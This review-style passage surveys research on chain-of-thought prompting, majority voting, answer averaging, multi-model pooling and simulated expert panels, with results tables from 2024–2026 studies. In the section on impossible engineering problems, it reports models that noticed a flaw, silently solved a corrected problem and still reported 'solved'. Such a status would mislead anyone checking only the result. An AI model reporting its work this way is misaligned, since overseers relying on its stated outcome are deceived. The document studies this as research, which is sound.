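On the grammar task, GPT-4o's score fell by 23.1 points with chain-of-thought. That is a better estimate of the effect of reasoning than the paper's most striking figure, a drop of 36.3 points, which compares GPT-4o answering directly with a different model, o1-preview. The effect varied between models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better with chain-of-thought.

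Liu and colleagues argue that language is poorly suited to some of these tasks. A description such as "brown eyes, short hair" fits all five faces, so writing it focuses the model on details that don't tell the faces apart. The same could happen when a model describes a design sketch before rating it.

The apartment task is the closest to rating materials, because the model has to weigh 80 statements about each apartment's features. With chain-of-thought, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 81% to 95% when one apartment was clearly best, and from 50% to 62% when the top two were close. But this task had an answer key, because GPT-4o had scored every statement from −5 to 5 and the best apartment was the one with the highest average. Liu and colleagues point out that this turns the choice into a sum. A helmet designer has no such key, and lightness and impact resistance may not be equally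 important.

By 2026, researchers could test the effect of reasoning by switching it on and off in the same model, which is a cleaner comparison than o1-preview against GPT-4o. *SyntaxBench* (2026) did this for tasks that involve individual letters, such as recognising palindromes. Qwen3.6-27B did better with reasoning off when the prompt contained one example, and Gemma4-31B did about equally well either way on most tasks. In *BrainBench* (2026), extended reasoning helped with questions about what people mean in social situations. It hurt on some questions about everyday physics, where it sometimes led the model from a correct first answer to a wrong one.

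The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy often rises with the length of the reasoning, peaks and then falls. Part of the fall may occur because models write more on harder questions. Varying the permitted length on the same questions would separate the effect of length from that of difficulty.

### Twenty-five answers to each question

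Most of these studies report average accuracy, which is a poor measure of whether a model gives the same answer twice. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) measured both accuracy and consistency in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*. They used GPQA Diamond, which has 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and asked each question 25 times per condition. One prompt told the model to answer directly, without explanation, another told it to think step by step, and a third added no instruction and prescribed no answer format.

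The table compares the step-by-step prompt with the direct one. The last column concerns the share of questions that a model answered correctly all 25 times.

| Model | Reasoning model? | Change in average accuracy | Change in share right 25 times out of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | no | +13.5% | significant fall |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | no | +11.7% | +10.1% |
| GPT-4o | no | between +4.4% and +11.7% | no significant change |
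| Gemini 1.5 Pro | no | between +4.4% and +11.7% | −17.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | no | +4.4% (not significant) | significant fall |
| o4-mini | yes | +3.1% | no significant change |
| o3-mini | yes | +2.9% | no significant change |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | yes | −3.3% | −13.1% |

Chain-of-thought can raise a model's average accuracy while reducing the number of questions it gets right every time. Suppose a model that answers directly always gets 40 of 100 questions right and gets each of the other 60 right 20% of the time, for an average accuracy of 52%. When it writes out its steps, it gets each of the 40 easy questions right 98% of the time and each of the 60 hard ones right 45% of the time, so its average rises to 66%. But its chance of answering an easy question correctly 25 times in a row is now 0.98²⁵, or about 60%, so it would get only about 24 questions right on all 25 attempts, down from 40.

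Meincke and colleagues similarly explain their results by saying that chain-of-thought helps with difficult questions but introduces variation that causes occasional mistakes on easy ones. One would expect answers to vary more across repeated runs when each run uses different reasoning. A 2% failure rate will hardly matter to someone who takes a vote over several chains, but it might matter to someone who runs a safety calculation once.

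o4-mini gained 5.6% at a lower threshold, where a model only had to be right in most of its 25 attempts. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 7.1% when it had to be right at least 90% of the time. The step-by-step prompt also added about 10 to 20 seconds per request for the reasoning models, making them take 20 to 80% longer. It added 5 to 15 seconds for the other models, which took 35 to 600% longer.

The direct prompt forbids explanation, which makes chain-of-thought look more useful than it would be in ordinary use. With no instruction, many of the models wrote out some reasoning anyway, and asking for steps then added little. Both prompts left the reasoning models' built-in reasoning in place, so for those models the experiment measures only the effect of asking for more reasoning. This limitation applies even more now that reasoning models are common, though all eight models are well behind the current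 ones.

### Engineering benchmarks in 2026

As models get better at standard engineering questions, prompts have less room to improve their answers. *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on questions from nine engineering fields. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1 averaged above 4.30 out of 5, as graded by language models. *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) gave 13 newer models 52 single-topic mechanics problems. Eleven of the models solved at least 45 problems, and four solved all 52.

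Open-ended problems were harder, at least in 2025. *EngiBench* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) included 43 modelling-competition tasks with no single correct answer, and used the competitions' official criteria to mark them. The models tested scored far below human experts.

*TPS-CalcBench* (Zheng, Qiao and Huang, 2026) comes closer to testing chain-of-thought on engineering work. Its 420 questions are about heat shields for hypersonic vehicles, and an engineer can answer them with formulas, without a simulation. A language model scores each reply from 0 to 2 on eight aspects. The ordinary prompt already includes a request for solution steps. A second prompt gives a seven-step protocol: identify the flow regime, justify the formula, list the given values, check the units, calculate, check that the result is plausible, and interpret it.

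| Model | Choice of formula | Calculation | Stated assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.62 → 1.64 | 1.55 → 1.58 | 0.92 → 1.61 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1.71 → 1.73 | 1.66 → 1.68 | 1.03 → 1.68 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 1.10 → 1.14 | 1.21 → 1.25 | 0.61 → 1.22 |

The protocol barely changed how well the models chose formulas or calculated. It greatly increased the scores for stating assumptions, but this result needs caution because the seven steps closely match the judge's criteria, so the prompt largely lists what the judge rewards. With the ordinary prompt, DeepSeek V3.1 scored 1.38 for assumptions on the full set of questions and 1.03 on the subset used here, so part of its gain may depend on which questions the subset contains.

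Zheng and colleagues also looked for correct answers with poor reasoning. About 16% of GPT-5.2's answers within 10% of the correct value had reasoning that scored below 70 out of 100, compared with 40% for Gemini 3 Flash. In one proof, GPT-5.2 reached the expected conclusion using a theory that is not valid at hypersonic speeds, so someone who checked only the conclusion would have marked it correct.

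### Noticing an impossible problem and reporting it solved

In an October 2026 study, Yang and Wang found a different mismatch between reasoning and answer. Besides the standard problems, they wrote 30 pairs of harder ones, each with a valid version and a version made physically impossible by one changed value or assumption. Two independent solvers confirmed every answer and every impossibility. The models had to end each reply with "solved" or "cannot solve", with no warning in the prompt that a problem might be flawed.

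In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but cannot hold it down. A heavy load near the right end lifts the left end by 3.49 mm. The valid version includes a gauge reading that agrees with this, while the gauge in the flawed version shows the left end moving down by 2.84 mm. Given the flawed version, GPT-6 Astra answered "cannot solve". Fable 5.1 pointed out the contradiction, ignored the gauge, calculated the lifted beam and reported "solved". Sonnet 5 took the reading as proof that the left end stayed down, and Haiku 4.5 based its calculation on it.

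Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 gave 90 replies to flawed problems, and 12 of those replies did not reject the problem. All 12 stated the flaw, and 11 answered a corrected problem. An engineer who read the whole reply would see what the model had done, but a program that read only the status would not. The evidence is fairly narrow, because eight of the 12 cases involve the beam and gauge problem, where ignoring a faulty gauge is a natural repair. AI raters decided which replies stated the flaw, and no human checked their decisions.

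The result also depended on the answer format. In a retest, Yang and Wang replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason. Sonnet 5 reached a usage limit, so its results cover only 16 pairs.

| Model | Flawed problems rejected, original format | Flawed problems rejected, new format | Valid problems solved, original → new format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 12 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 28 → 30 |
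| Opus 4.8 | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 24 → 19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 → 25 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 11 → 7 |

Opus 5 rejected 12 flawed problems here, after rejecting 23, 26 and 29 in three earlier runs with the original format, so a single run can be very misleading. Yang and Wang could not tell whether the provider had changed the model or whether its answers vary that much.

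A language model can accept an impossible design even when it can calculate the limit accurately. In *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits* (2026), Yang and Wang tested this with beams loaded beyond collapse and disks spun beyond bursting. When asked for a full set of results, Opus 5 rejected only one of 20 impossible beams, although it calculated the limit precisely in all ten separate tests. When asked only whether a stated load or speed was feasible, it rejected every impossible design in a new set and accepted every possible one.

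Newer models did much better. Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each rejected all 38 impossible designs in the main set without a false alarm, so asking for a full solution does not inevitably cause the failure.

### Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) summarises earlier work as finding that written reasoning is often unfaithful. The paper reviews that work to support its own theory and does not test faithfulness itself.

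Reasoning can be unfaithful because the question stays in the model's context while it writes. The question alone may already make a rating of 4 for steel very likely, and the model may then produce reasons that fit a 4. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports a similar problem in which reasoning models, given multiple-choice questions about what other people know and believe, often worked backwards from the options and justified one of them. Making the models reason before matching their result to an option reduced the problem.

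In 11 of the 12 replies that Yang and Wang collected, however, the numbers followed from the corrected problem that the model described. Only the status was inconsistent with the reasoning, so these replies don't show that the reasoning was invented after the fact.

A direct test is to change a step and see whether the answer changes. In the soil problem, a researcher could replace the PI of 20 with 5 and let the model continue. Since 5 is less than 7.3, the answer should change from CL to ML. A model that still answers CL without correcting the number has not used that step. GPT-4 gave materials higher ratings after writing a passage, which hints that the reasoning had some influence, although the wording of the prompt also changed.

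### Ratings without a right answer

Ratings differ from calculations because no fixed rule turns the reasons into a number. If a model gives a steel helmet 2 for lightness, 8 for strength and 8 for cost, and combines these in a weighted sum, the score depends on the weights.

| Weight on lightness | Weight on strength | Weight on cost | Score for steel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 3.8 |
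| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 6.8 |

The arithmetic is correct in every row. Chain-of-thought can make such a sum more reliable, but it cannot establish the right weights, which experts may disagree about.

In *What If Chain-of-Thought Is Not Enough?*, Jansen (2026) trained models to reason in roughly this way, by listing options and criteria, weighting the criteria and adding up the scores. The largest model, with 27 billion parameters, got all the sums right on 95 of 100 questions. The smallest, with 0.8 billion, did so on only two. This measures whether the arithmetic is consistent, not whether the weights are sensible. Jansen compares the trained models with the same models before training, so the experiment does not isolate the benefit of weighted criteria over ordinary chain-of-thought.

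Some parts of a rating involve calculation. At equal thickness, a steel shell weighs about seven times as much as a plastic one. But the bending stiffness of a flat sheet is proportional to its elastic modulus times the cube of its thickness, and steel's modulus is nearly 90 times that of ABS, a common helmet plastic. At equal stiffness, the steel can be less than a quarter as thick, so it weighs only about 1.7 times as much. Written steps should help a model do this calculation correctly, but the model must still choose whether to compare shells at equal thickness, stiffness or impact resistance, because the survey question doesn't specify.

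There is little direct evidence on ratings, and it is mixed. The survey by Sprague and colleagues includes one study in which chain-of-thought greatly improved the rating of dialogues, and others in which it did not improve essay scoring. *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024) compared GPT-4's ratings with people's. With "Let's think step-by-step" added to the prompt, the model sometimes gave its score before its reasons, so the reasons could not affect the score. When the researchers required the reasons first, agreement with people was still 0.15 lower than without chain-of-thought. Together with the material study, these results give little reason to expect written reasoning to bring a model's ratings closer to people's.

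Written reasoning may be more useful for showing the assumptions behind a rating. A score of 5 out of 10 for steel could mean that steel is mediocre in any helmet, or that it suits a wire face guard but not a shell. The score alone doesn't show which is meant, just as marking the beam problems "solved" hid their flaws. A researcher could ask for the assumed design in a separate field beside the score and check whether models and experts who assume the same design agree more closely. The extra field could change the scores, so the researcher would also need to collect ratings without it.

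## Parallel sampling: what many independent answers can and cannot correct

Chain-of-thought prompting can make a model's answers vary more from run to run. Parallel sampling uses this variation by drawing several answers to the same question and combining them. Voting over many answers has brought large gains in mathematics, while averaging many numerical estimates from one model has usually brought small ones. The size of the gain depends on whether the model's mistakes vary between runs, because combining answers cancels only those that do.

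### Self-consistency

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, ran the first large test of parallel sampling. They gave four models solved examples with written reasoning, drew 40 replies to each question, and took the most common final answer. They compared that answer with a single greedy answer to the same prompt.

| Test | Model | One greedy answer | Vote over 40 answers |
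|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | PaLM-540B | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| GSM8K | GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1% | 78.0% |
| GSM8K | UL2-20B | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| AQuA (algebra, multiple choice) | PaLM-540B | 35.8% | 48.3% |
| StrategyQA (everyday knowledge, yes or no) | PaLM-540B | 75.3% | 81.6% |
| ARC-challenge (school science) | PaLM-540B | 85.2% | 88.7% |

These numbers are out of date, because current models answer nearly all GSM8K questions correctly on the first attempt, which leaves almost no errors for a vote to correct.

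Most of the gain came from the first 5 or 10 answers. Varied reasoning helped more than varied prompts. With LaMDA-137B on GSM8K, a single greedy answer was right 17.1% of the time. Putting the solved examples in 40 different orders and voting over the greedy answers raised this to 19.2%, while voting over 40 sampled replies to one prompt raised it to 27.7%. The more of the 40 answers agreed, the more often the winning answer was right.

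Wang and colleagues also report that voting helps on tasks where chain-of-thought lowers accuracy. In one test, PaLM-540B judged whether one sentence follows from another. It was right 85.8% of the time when answering directly, 81.0% with one chain of reasoning, and 88.4% with a vote over 40 chains. Comparing the vote with the direct answer favours chain-of-thought, because the model answered directly only once. A vote over 40 direct answers would show how much of the gain came from the reasoning.

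### A vote strengthens the most common answer

Suppose that a question has two possible answers and that each reply is right with probability p, independently of the others. For an odd number of replies k, the majority is right with probability

P = Σ C(k, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from (k + 1)/2 to k

where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i replies out of k. With p = 0.6 and five replies, the terms for three, four and five right answers are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, which add up to 0.68.

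| One answer is right | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 25 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 68% | 85% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% |

Voting therefore makes a model worse on any two-option question that it usually gets wrong. With more than two options, the right answer only has to be more common than each wrong one. If it comes up 40% of the time and six wrong answers come up 10% of the time each, a large vote will almost always choose it. This is often the case in mathematics, where different mistakes lead to different wrong numbers. But if the right answer comes up 40% of the time and one tempting mistake comes up 45% of the time, a large vote will usually choose the mistake.

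Wang, Zhang and Wang (2026) observed both patterns in *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking*. They tested four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, two of them reasoning models, on seven datasets, four covering competition mathematics and the others science, general knowledge and web research. They drew 256 answers to each question and used them to estimate the accuracy of votes of every size up to 128. On some questions the models were always right or always wrong, so voting changed nothing. On others, accuracy rose towards 100% or fell towards zero as the vote grew. The remaining questions showed no clear trend.

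A dataset's average accuracy can keep rising with more votes even as some questions get worse, as long as the gains on other questions are larger. Wang, Zhang and Wang compared the number of votes per question that gave each dataset its highest accuracy with the smallest number that gave each question its own best result. Depending on the model and dataset, the average question needed 6% to 50% as many votes as the number that was best for the dataset. The lowest figure was for Qwen3-4B on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

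Part of this waste is hard to avoid, because nobody can tell an improving question from a declining one without knowing the answer. The researchers trained a small predictor to estimate from the model's internal state how many samples a question needs. It cut running time and memory use by more than half with little change in accuracy. But it was trained on questions with known answers, and the helmet question and others like it have no known answer.

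### Fresh answers against revised answers

In sequential sampling, a person shows the model its earlier answer and asks it to try again, rather than asking afresh each time as in parallel sampling. In principle this should do better, because each attempt can build on the last. But Gu, De and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* and found that sequential sampling did worse.

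They used reasoning models from the Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1-Distill and Gemini 2.5 families on 30 competition mathematics problems (AIME 2025) and 167 programming problems (LiveCodeBench). For parallel sampling, they took a vote on the mathematics answers and chose the program that passed the most tests. For sequential sampling, they showed the model either its last solution or all its previous ones, for up to eight rounds. With the same number of solutions, parallel sampling was more accurate than sequential sampling in both subjects. The mathematics result is less precise, because each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 percentage points.

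Gu and colleagues tested three possible reasons:

- **Combining the answers.** Parallel sampling ends with a vote or a selection, so the researchers applied the same step to the sequential answers. This narrowed the gap on programming but did not close it, and brought no gain in mathematics.
- **Longer prompts.** Earlier solutions make the prompt longer. But when the researchers put about 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code before each problem, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 63.2% of them at the first attempt, compared with 62.2% without the extra text.
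- **Less exploration.** With earlier solutions in the prompt, the models reasoned for less time and often produced near copies. On a similarity scale where 1 is the maximum, Gemini 2.5 Flash's programs averaged 0.88 when sampled in parallel and about 0.96 when sampled in sequence.

The third explanation had the most support. In one example, Qwen3-14B repeated a faulty argument in its seventh and eighth solutions and answered 147 both times instead of the correct 735. Useful feedback could break the pattern. When the researchers supplied error messages from the full set of tests, including those normally hidden from the model, sequential sampling caught up with parallel sampling for two of three models.

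No such test exists for a rating of steel, so separate conversations are the safer choice. Asking for five estimates in a single reply is no substitute. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) points out that such estimates are interdependent, because the model writes each one with the earlier ones already in the text.

Most of the evidence for parallel sampling comes from mathematics and code. Gu and colleagues tested only these, mathematics makes up more than half of the datasets that Wang, Zhang and Wang used, and the largest gains from self-consistency were in arithmetic. These tasks all have an answer key, and each answer is either right or wrong. A rating from 0 to 10 can also be too high or too low, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

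### An average removes only the variation between runs

Let b be the model's bias on one question and s the standard deviation across repeated runs. If the runs are independent, the mean of k answers has

mean squared error = b² + s²/k

Only the second term shrinks as k grows. The table gives the square root of this error, which is in points on the scale.

| Bias | Standard deviation across runs | Error of one answer | Error of the mean of ten | Lowest possible error |
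|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.5 | 1.49 | 1.41 | 1.40 |
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.01 | 0.66 | 0.20 |

A bias of 1.4 is near the top of the range estimated for the zero-shot answers in the 2024 material study. The other values are illustrative. In the first row, making ten times as many requests reduces the error by only 5%. Subtracting 1 point from a single answer, the kind of correction that would have worked for the sketches, would reduce the error to 0.64.

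These errors measure distance from the experts' average. The errors in the first row are 2.66 for one answer and 2.61 for the mean of ten when measured against individual experts whose scores have a standard deviation of 2.2.

Unlike voting, averaging is guaranteed not to raise the expected MAE, because the mean of several answers is never further from an expert's score than those answers are on average.

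The bias in the formula is the model's bias on a single question. Even if a model's errors on different questions cancel, so that it has no overall bias, averaging its runs on each question would not remove those errors.

### Tests on numerical estimates

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) measured how much of a model's error repeats. They used 529 Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that few people know exactly. Fifteen open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters gave 2.51 million answers, about 350 per model for each question. The true values range over many powers of ten, so the researchers measured errors in powers of ten and averaged the logarithms of the answers.

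Averaging 30 answers reduced a model's error by a median of 1.7%, and by 5.4% at most. If the errors on each question had been equally likely to fall on either side of the true value, averaging 30 answers would have reduced it by 74% to 79%. For the median model, about 91% of the error variance came from mistakes that all its answers to a question shared. All 15 models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, but that tendency explained only about a sixth of the shared error.

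A higher temperature did not help much. For four of the models, raising it from 0.4 to 1.0 more than quadrupled the spread across runs but changed the error of a ten-answer average by at most about 1%.

Fortuna and Bertalanič switched off the models' reasoning modes and tested none of the leading commercial models. Brenne and Meske (2026), in *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, ran GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 30 times each on eight estimation tasks and let them reason before answering. Five tasks were Fermi problems, and three were forecasts of a company's next share price or subscriber count from past figures. Some of the results clearly show the two terms of the formula.

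| Task | Model | Average error of one answer | Error of the mean of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units of blood donated per day | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.2% | 1.1% |
| Units of blood donated per day | GPT-5 | 20.1% | 9.4% |
| Cost of rebuilding New York's subway | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 421% | 403% |
| Share price of an online retailer | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.6% | 22.6% |

Gemini's blood estimates were scattered around the true value, so averaging cancelled most of the error. Claude's share-price estimates were all too low, so the average was too low as well. Averaging leaves the error unchanged only when every answer is on the same side of the true value.

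Over all eight tasks, averaging reduced the mean error from 34% to 29% for GPT-5, from 70% to 61% for Gemini and from 34% to 32% for Claude. These improvements are larger than the small open models', but the error measures differ and eight tasks is a very small sample. The subway question alone accounts for most of Gemini's error.

### Repeated ratings

Few researchers have tested repeated sampling on ratings, and none of the material-selection studies did. The closest evidence comes from *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), which compares GPT-5's ratings with those of 36 people. GPT-5 matched the average rating of all 36 about as well as the mean of two randomly chosen people did. Averaging more people's ratings improved the match substantially, but averaging several GPT-5 ratings improved it only modestly. Averaging helps less with one model because its repeated ratings share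 the same biases, whereas different people's tastes partly cancel out.

The sketch ratings by Edwards and colleagues fit this pattern. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4o's bias hardly changed between runs, so averaging the runs would remove almost none of it.

The method of combining answers matters most when the answers form two groups. Suppose a model bases its scores on a full steel shell in some runs and a wire face guard in others, giving the scores in the first row below. Each other row changes one of those scores.

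| Eleven scores for steel | Mean | Median | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 7, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 4.9 | 3 | 8 |
| 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 5.3 | 7 | 8 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 7, 8, 8, 8 | 4.4 | 3 | 2 |

The mean is stable, but it's a score that the model never gave and that suits neither design. The median and the vote each give a score that suits one design, but a single changed answer can switch them to the other. MAE can't show which of the three is best, because if half the experts answer 2 and half answer 8, every score from 2 to 8 has an MAE of 3.

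If the scores form two groups, it would be more useful to report both, along with the design each assumes. If they form one group with an occasional stray answer, the median is a sensible choice.

### Pooling different models

If one model keeps repeating its own mistakes, asking several models may seem the obvious remedy. It works to the extent that their mistakes differ. Suppose that the errors of k models vary from question to question with variance σ², and that the average correlation between two models' errors is ρ. The variance of their mean error is then

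σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

which is the variance that this many independent models would have:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

This number cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many models there are. Any bias that all the models share is additional, and adding more models does not reduce it. The same formula applies to one model's answers to several different prompts.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied it to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and even an unlimited number of similar models would be equivalent to only 2.6.

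The nine-model vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimates that nine independent models with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. On two other datasets, the vote did worse than the best model by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong on 9% of the questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models also did worse than the best model, with 84.3% of the questions right compared with 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

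Pooling helped a little more with Fermi problems. Fortuna and Bertalanič found a correlation of 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models. By the formula, 30 answers from the same model are worth 1.1 independent ones, and 30 from different models are worth 1.65. Mixing five models of similar accuracy gave an error 6.6% lower than averaging repeated answers from each model alone. But none of the 4,928 possible mixtures was significantly better than repeated answers from the most accurate model. Giving each of five models a different method for breaking down the problem reduced the error by 4.6%, but this was not significant after correction for the number of prompts tried.

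Brenne and Meske pooled ten answers from each of their three models. The error of the pooled mean averaged 22% over the eight tasks, compared with 29% for the best single model, but most of that advantage comes from the subway question. On the other seven tasks, the pool's error averaged 15%, compared with 12% for Gemini alone.

Models can also discuss their answers before these are combined, but the results conflict. Discussion beat the average of 36 independent answers on a picture-estimation task in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), but three rounds of discussion barely improved the Fermi estimates.

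Pooling answers may become less useful as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random. The more accurate the two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched, even when the models came from different companies.

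Kim and colleagues also asked 20 models to rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, a task closer to rating materials. For models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65. This figure probably overstates how much the models have in common, because each error is the difference between a model's rating and one human rating. If that human rating is unusually low, every model appears to score too high. Even if the models' own errors were independent and varied as much as the human rating does, their measured errors would have a correlation of 0.5. Comparing the models with the average of many experts, as the material survey would allow, would largely remove this effect.

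A researcher can also learn from past questions how much weight to give each model. Douven (2026) tried this in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* with 15 models that estimated the probability of real events. He scored the estimates by their average squared distance from the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. On 94 questions settled after the models' training ended, the mean of the 15 estimates scored 0.313 and the median 0.343. Both were worse than always answering 50%, which would have scored 0.25. The mean probably did better than the median only because it was less extreme.

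Weights learned from 160 earlier questions lowered the score to 0.241, just below 0.25. The largest weights tended to go to models whose errors differed from the others', largely regardless of their accuracy. Nine of the 15 models had negative weights, so a high estimate from one of them lowered the combined estimate.

For engineering ratings, learning such weights would require a set of questions that experts had already scored. Using the same set to correct a model's bias would be simpler. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested such a correction by fitting a straight line between the models' estimates and the true values on nine tenths of the questions and applying it to the rest. The average of 30 answers had an error 1.5% lower than that of a single uncorrected answer without the correction, and 4.3% lower with it. The correction removed the models' overall bias but left their errors on individual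 questions almost unchanged.

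## Simulated expert panels for risk estimates, and how their spread compares with that of people

Averaging cancels only the errors that differ between answers, so a panel of experts is most useful when its members make different mistakes. Engineers have long used such panels to estimate risks that nobody can measure directly, such as the chance of a severe accident at a nuclear plant. Researchers have recently tried replacing the people with language models that play different experts. The simulated panels' probabilities were often close to those from human panels, but their estimates of counts and costs could differ from the human ones several-fold. The simulated experts also disagreed less than real ones did, so agreement within a simulated panel is weak evidence that its estimate is right.

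### How human panels work

Formal expert elicitation uses a fixed procedure to turn expert opinions into numbers. The best-known procedure is the Delphi method, which the research organisation RAND developed in the 1950s. Experts read the same briefing, then privately write their estimates and reasons. A facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary that includes the reasoning behind unusual answers. The experts revise their estimates, and the process repeats until the answers settle or the planned number of rounds ends.

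*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses a variant called IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). Experts make private estimates, discuss them as a group, and then make second private estimates, which the organisers combine. For each quantity, an expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and the percentage chance that the true value lies between the two extremes. The protocol uses this format to reduce overconfidence.

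These procedures are slow and expensive. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) give the example of NUREG-1150, a study of accident risks at five US nuclear plants that took several hundred experts and several years. Even an ordinary three-round Delphi study takes three to four months, and an expert may charge several hundred dollars an hour. Estimating AI risks also requires people who understand both AI and the field where it might do harm, and few people do. Murray and colleagues needed up to a month of part-time work from each expert for a single risk calculation.

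### Five personas and two rounds

Lorenz and Fritz gave every role in a Delphi study to a language model. They used GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, both well behind the leading models of December 2026. Five copies of one model receive the same briefing but different personas, which are short descriptions of an expert's job, background and way of thinking. One is a compliance officer who thinks about how well controls work, and another is an AI security researcher with a doctorate. Each copy gives an estimate with reasons. Another copy mediates by summarising the estimates and arguments without recommending a number. The five copies then revise their estimates, and the mean is the panel's answer.

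Nobody knows the true values of the risks that such panels estimate, so Lorenz and Fritz first tried a related question with known answers. They used three benchmarks that report how often AI agents complete cybersecurity tasks. They hid one success rate, showed the panel the others along with descriptions of the agents, and asked for the missing number. The estimated and actual rates correlated at 0.87 to 0.95. On Cybench, one of the three, GPT-5.1 was off by 4.5 percentage points on average and Opus 4.1 by 4.9. When asked for the same rates from memory, the models were off by 18.9 and 13.4 points, so recall cannot explain the result.

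Some of this success requires little expertise. On the benchmark BountyBench, no agent detected more than 12.5% of the flaws, while agents fixed between 25% and 90% of them. An estimate that just repeats the average for the type of task therefore has a correlation of 0.79. The models reached about 0.82 with the names and descriptions hidden, and more than 0.92 with full information. Cybench is the better test, because the correlation there was near zero or negative without the descriptions and above 0.85 with them.

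The tests with known answers also seem to have left out the second round. The researchers sent 600 requests to GPT-5.1 for BountyBench, exactly enough for five personas to estimate each of 30 hidden values under four levels of information, with none left for a mediator or revisions. The tests are therefore good evidence that the average of five personas can be accurate, but no evidence that Delphi-style feedback helps.

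### Agreement with two human panels

Lorenz and Fritz used two human expert panels for comparison, which Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) had questioned for *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. For each task described to them, the experts estimated how likely an attacker would be to succeed with the help of an AI system able to complete that task, given a 25% chance of success without AI.

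| Comparison | Mean absolute difference |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and human Panel A | 5.0 percentage points |
| Opus 4.1 and human Panel A | 12.8 percentage points |
| Human Panels A and B | 16.6 percentage points |

Lorenz and Fritz correctly emphasise that GPT-5.1 was closer to a human panel than the two human panels were to each other, but this comparison uses Panel A, which the models resemble more. GPT-5.1 must have differed from Panel B by at least 11.6 points (16.6 − 5.0). Panel B's estimates were systematically lower than Panel A's, and Opus 4.1's were systematically higher. If that holds for every question, Opus 4.1 differed from Panel B by about 29 points (12.8 + 16.6). When two human panels are this far apart, many estimates will fall near one of them.

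The comparison also covers only five questions, since the GPT-5.1 run took 55 requests and each question needs eleven (two for each of the five personas and one for the mediator). On one question, the models answered 51% to 61% and the people 30% to 39%, so that question accounts for at least 12 of the 25 points that separate GPT-5.1 from Panel A in total. The experts had noticed the task was easier than its difficulty rating suggested, while the models may have relied on the rating.

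In an expanded version of the paper, Lorenz and Fritz repeated a 2019 expert study of how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level. For 2050 under strong warming, the human median was 120 mm, while both models' estimates were about 65 mm. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. They conclude that the models' estimates are close to people's near known starting values and diverge on distant extrapolations. The 2050 result fits this poorly, since 2050 was the nearest date and the models' estimates were about half the experts' median.

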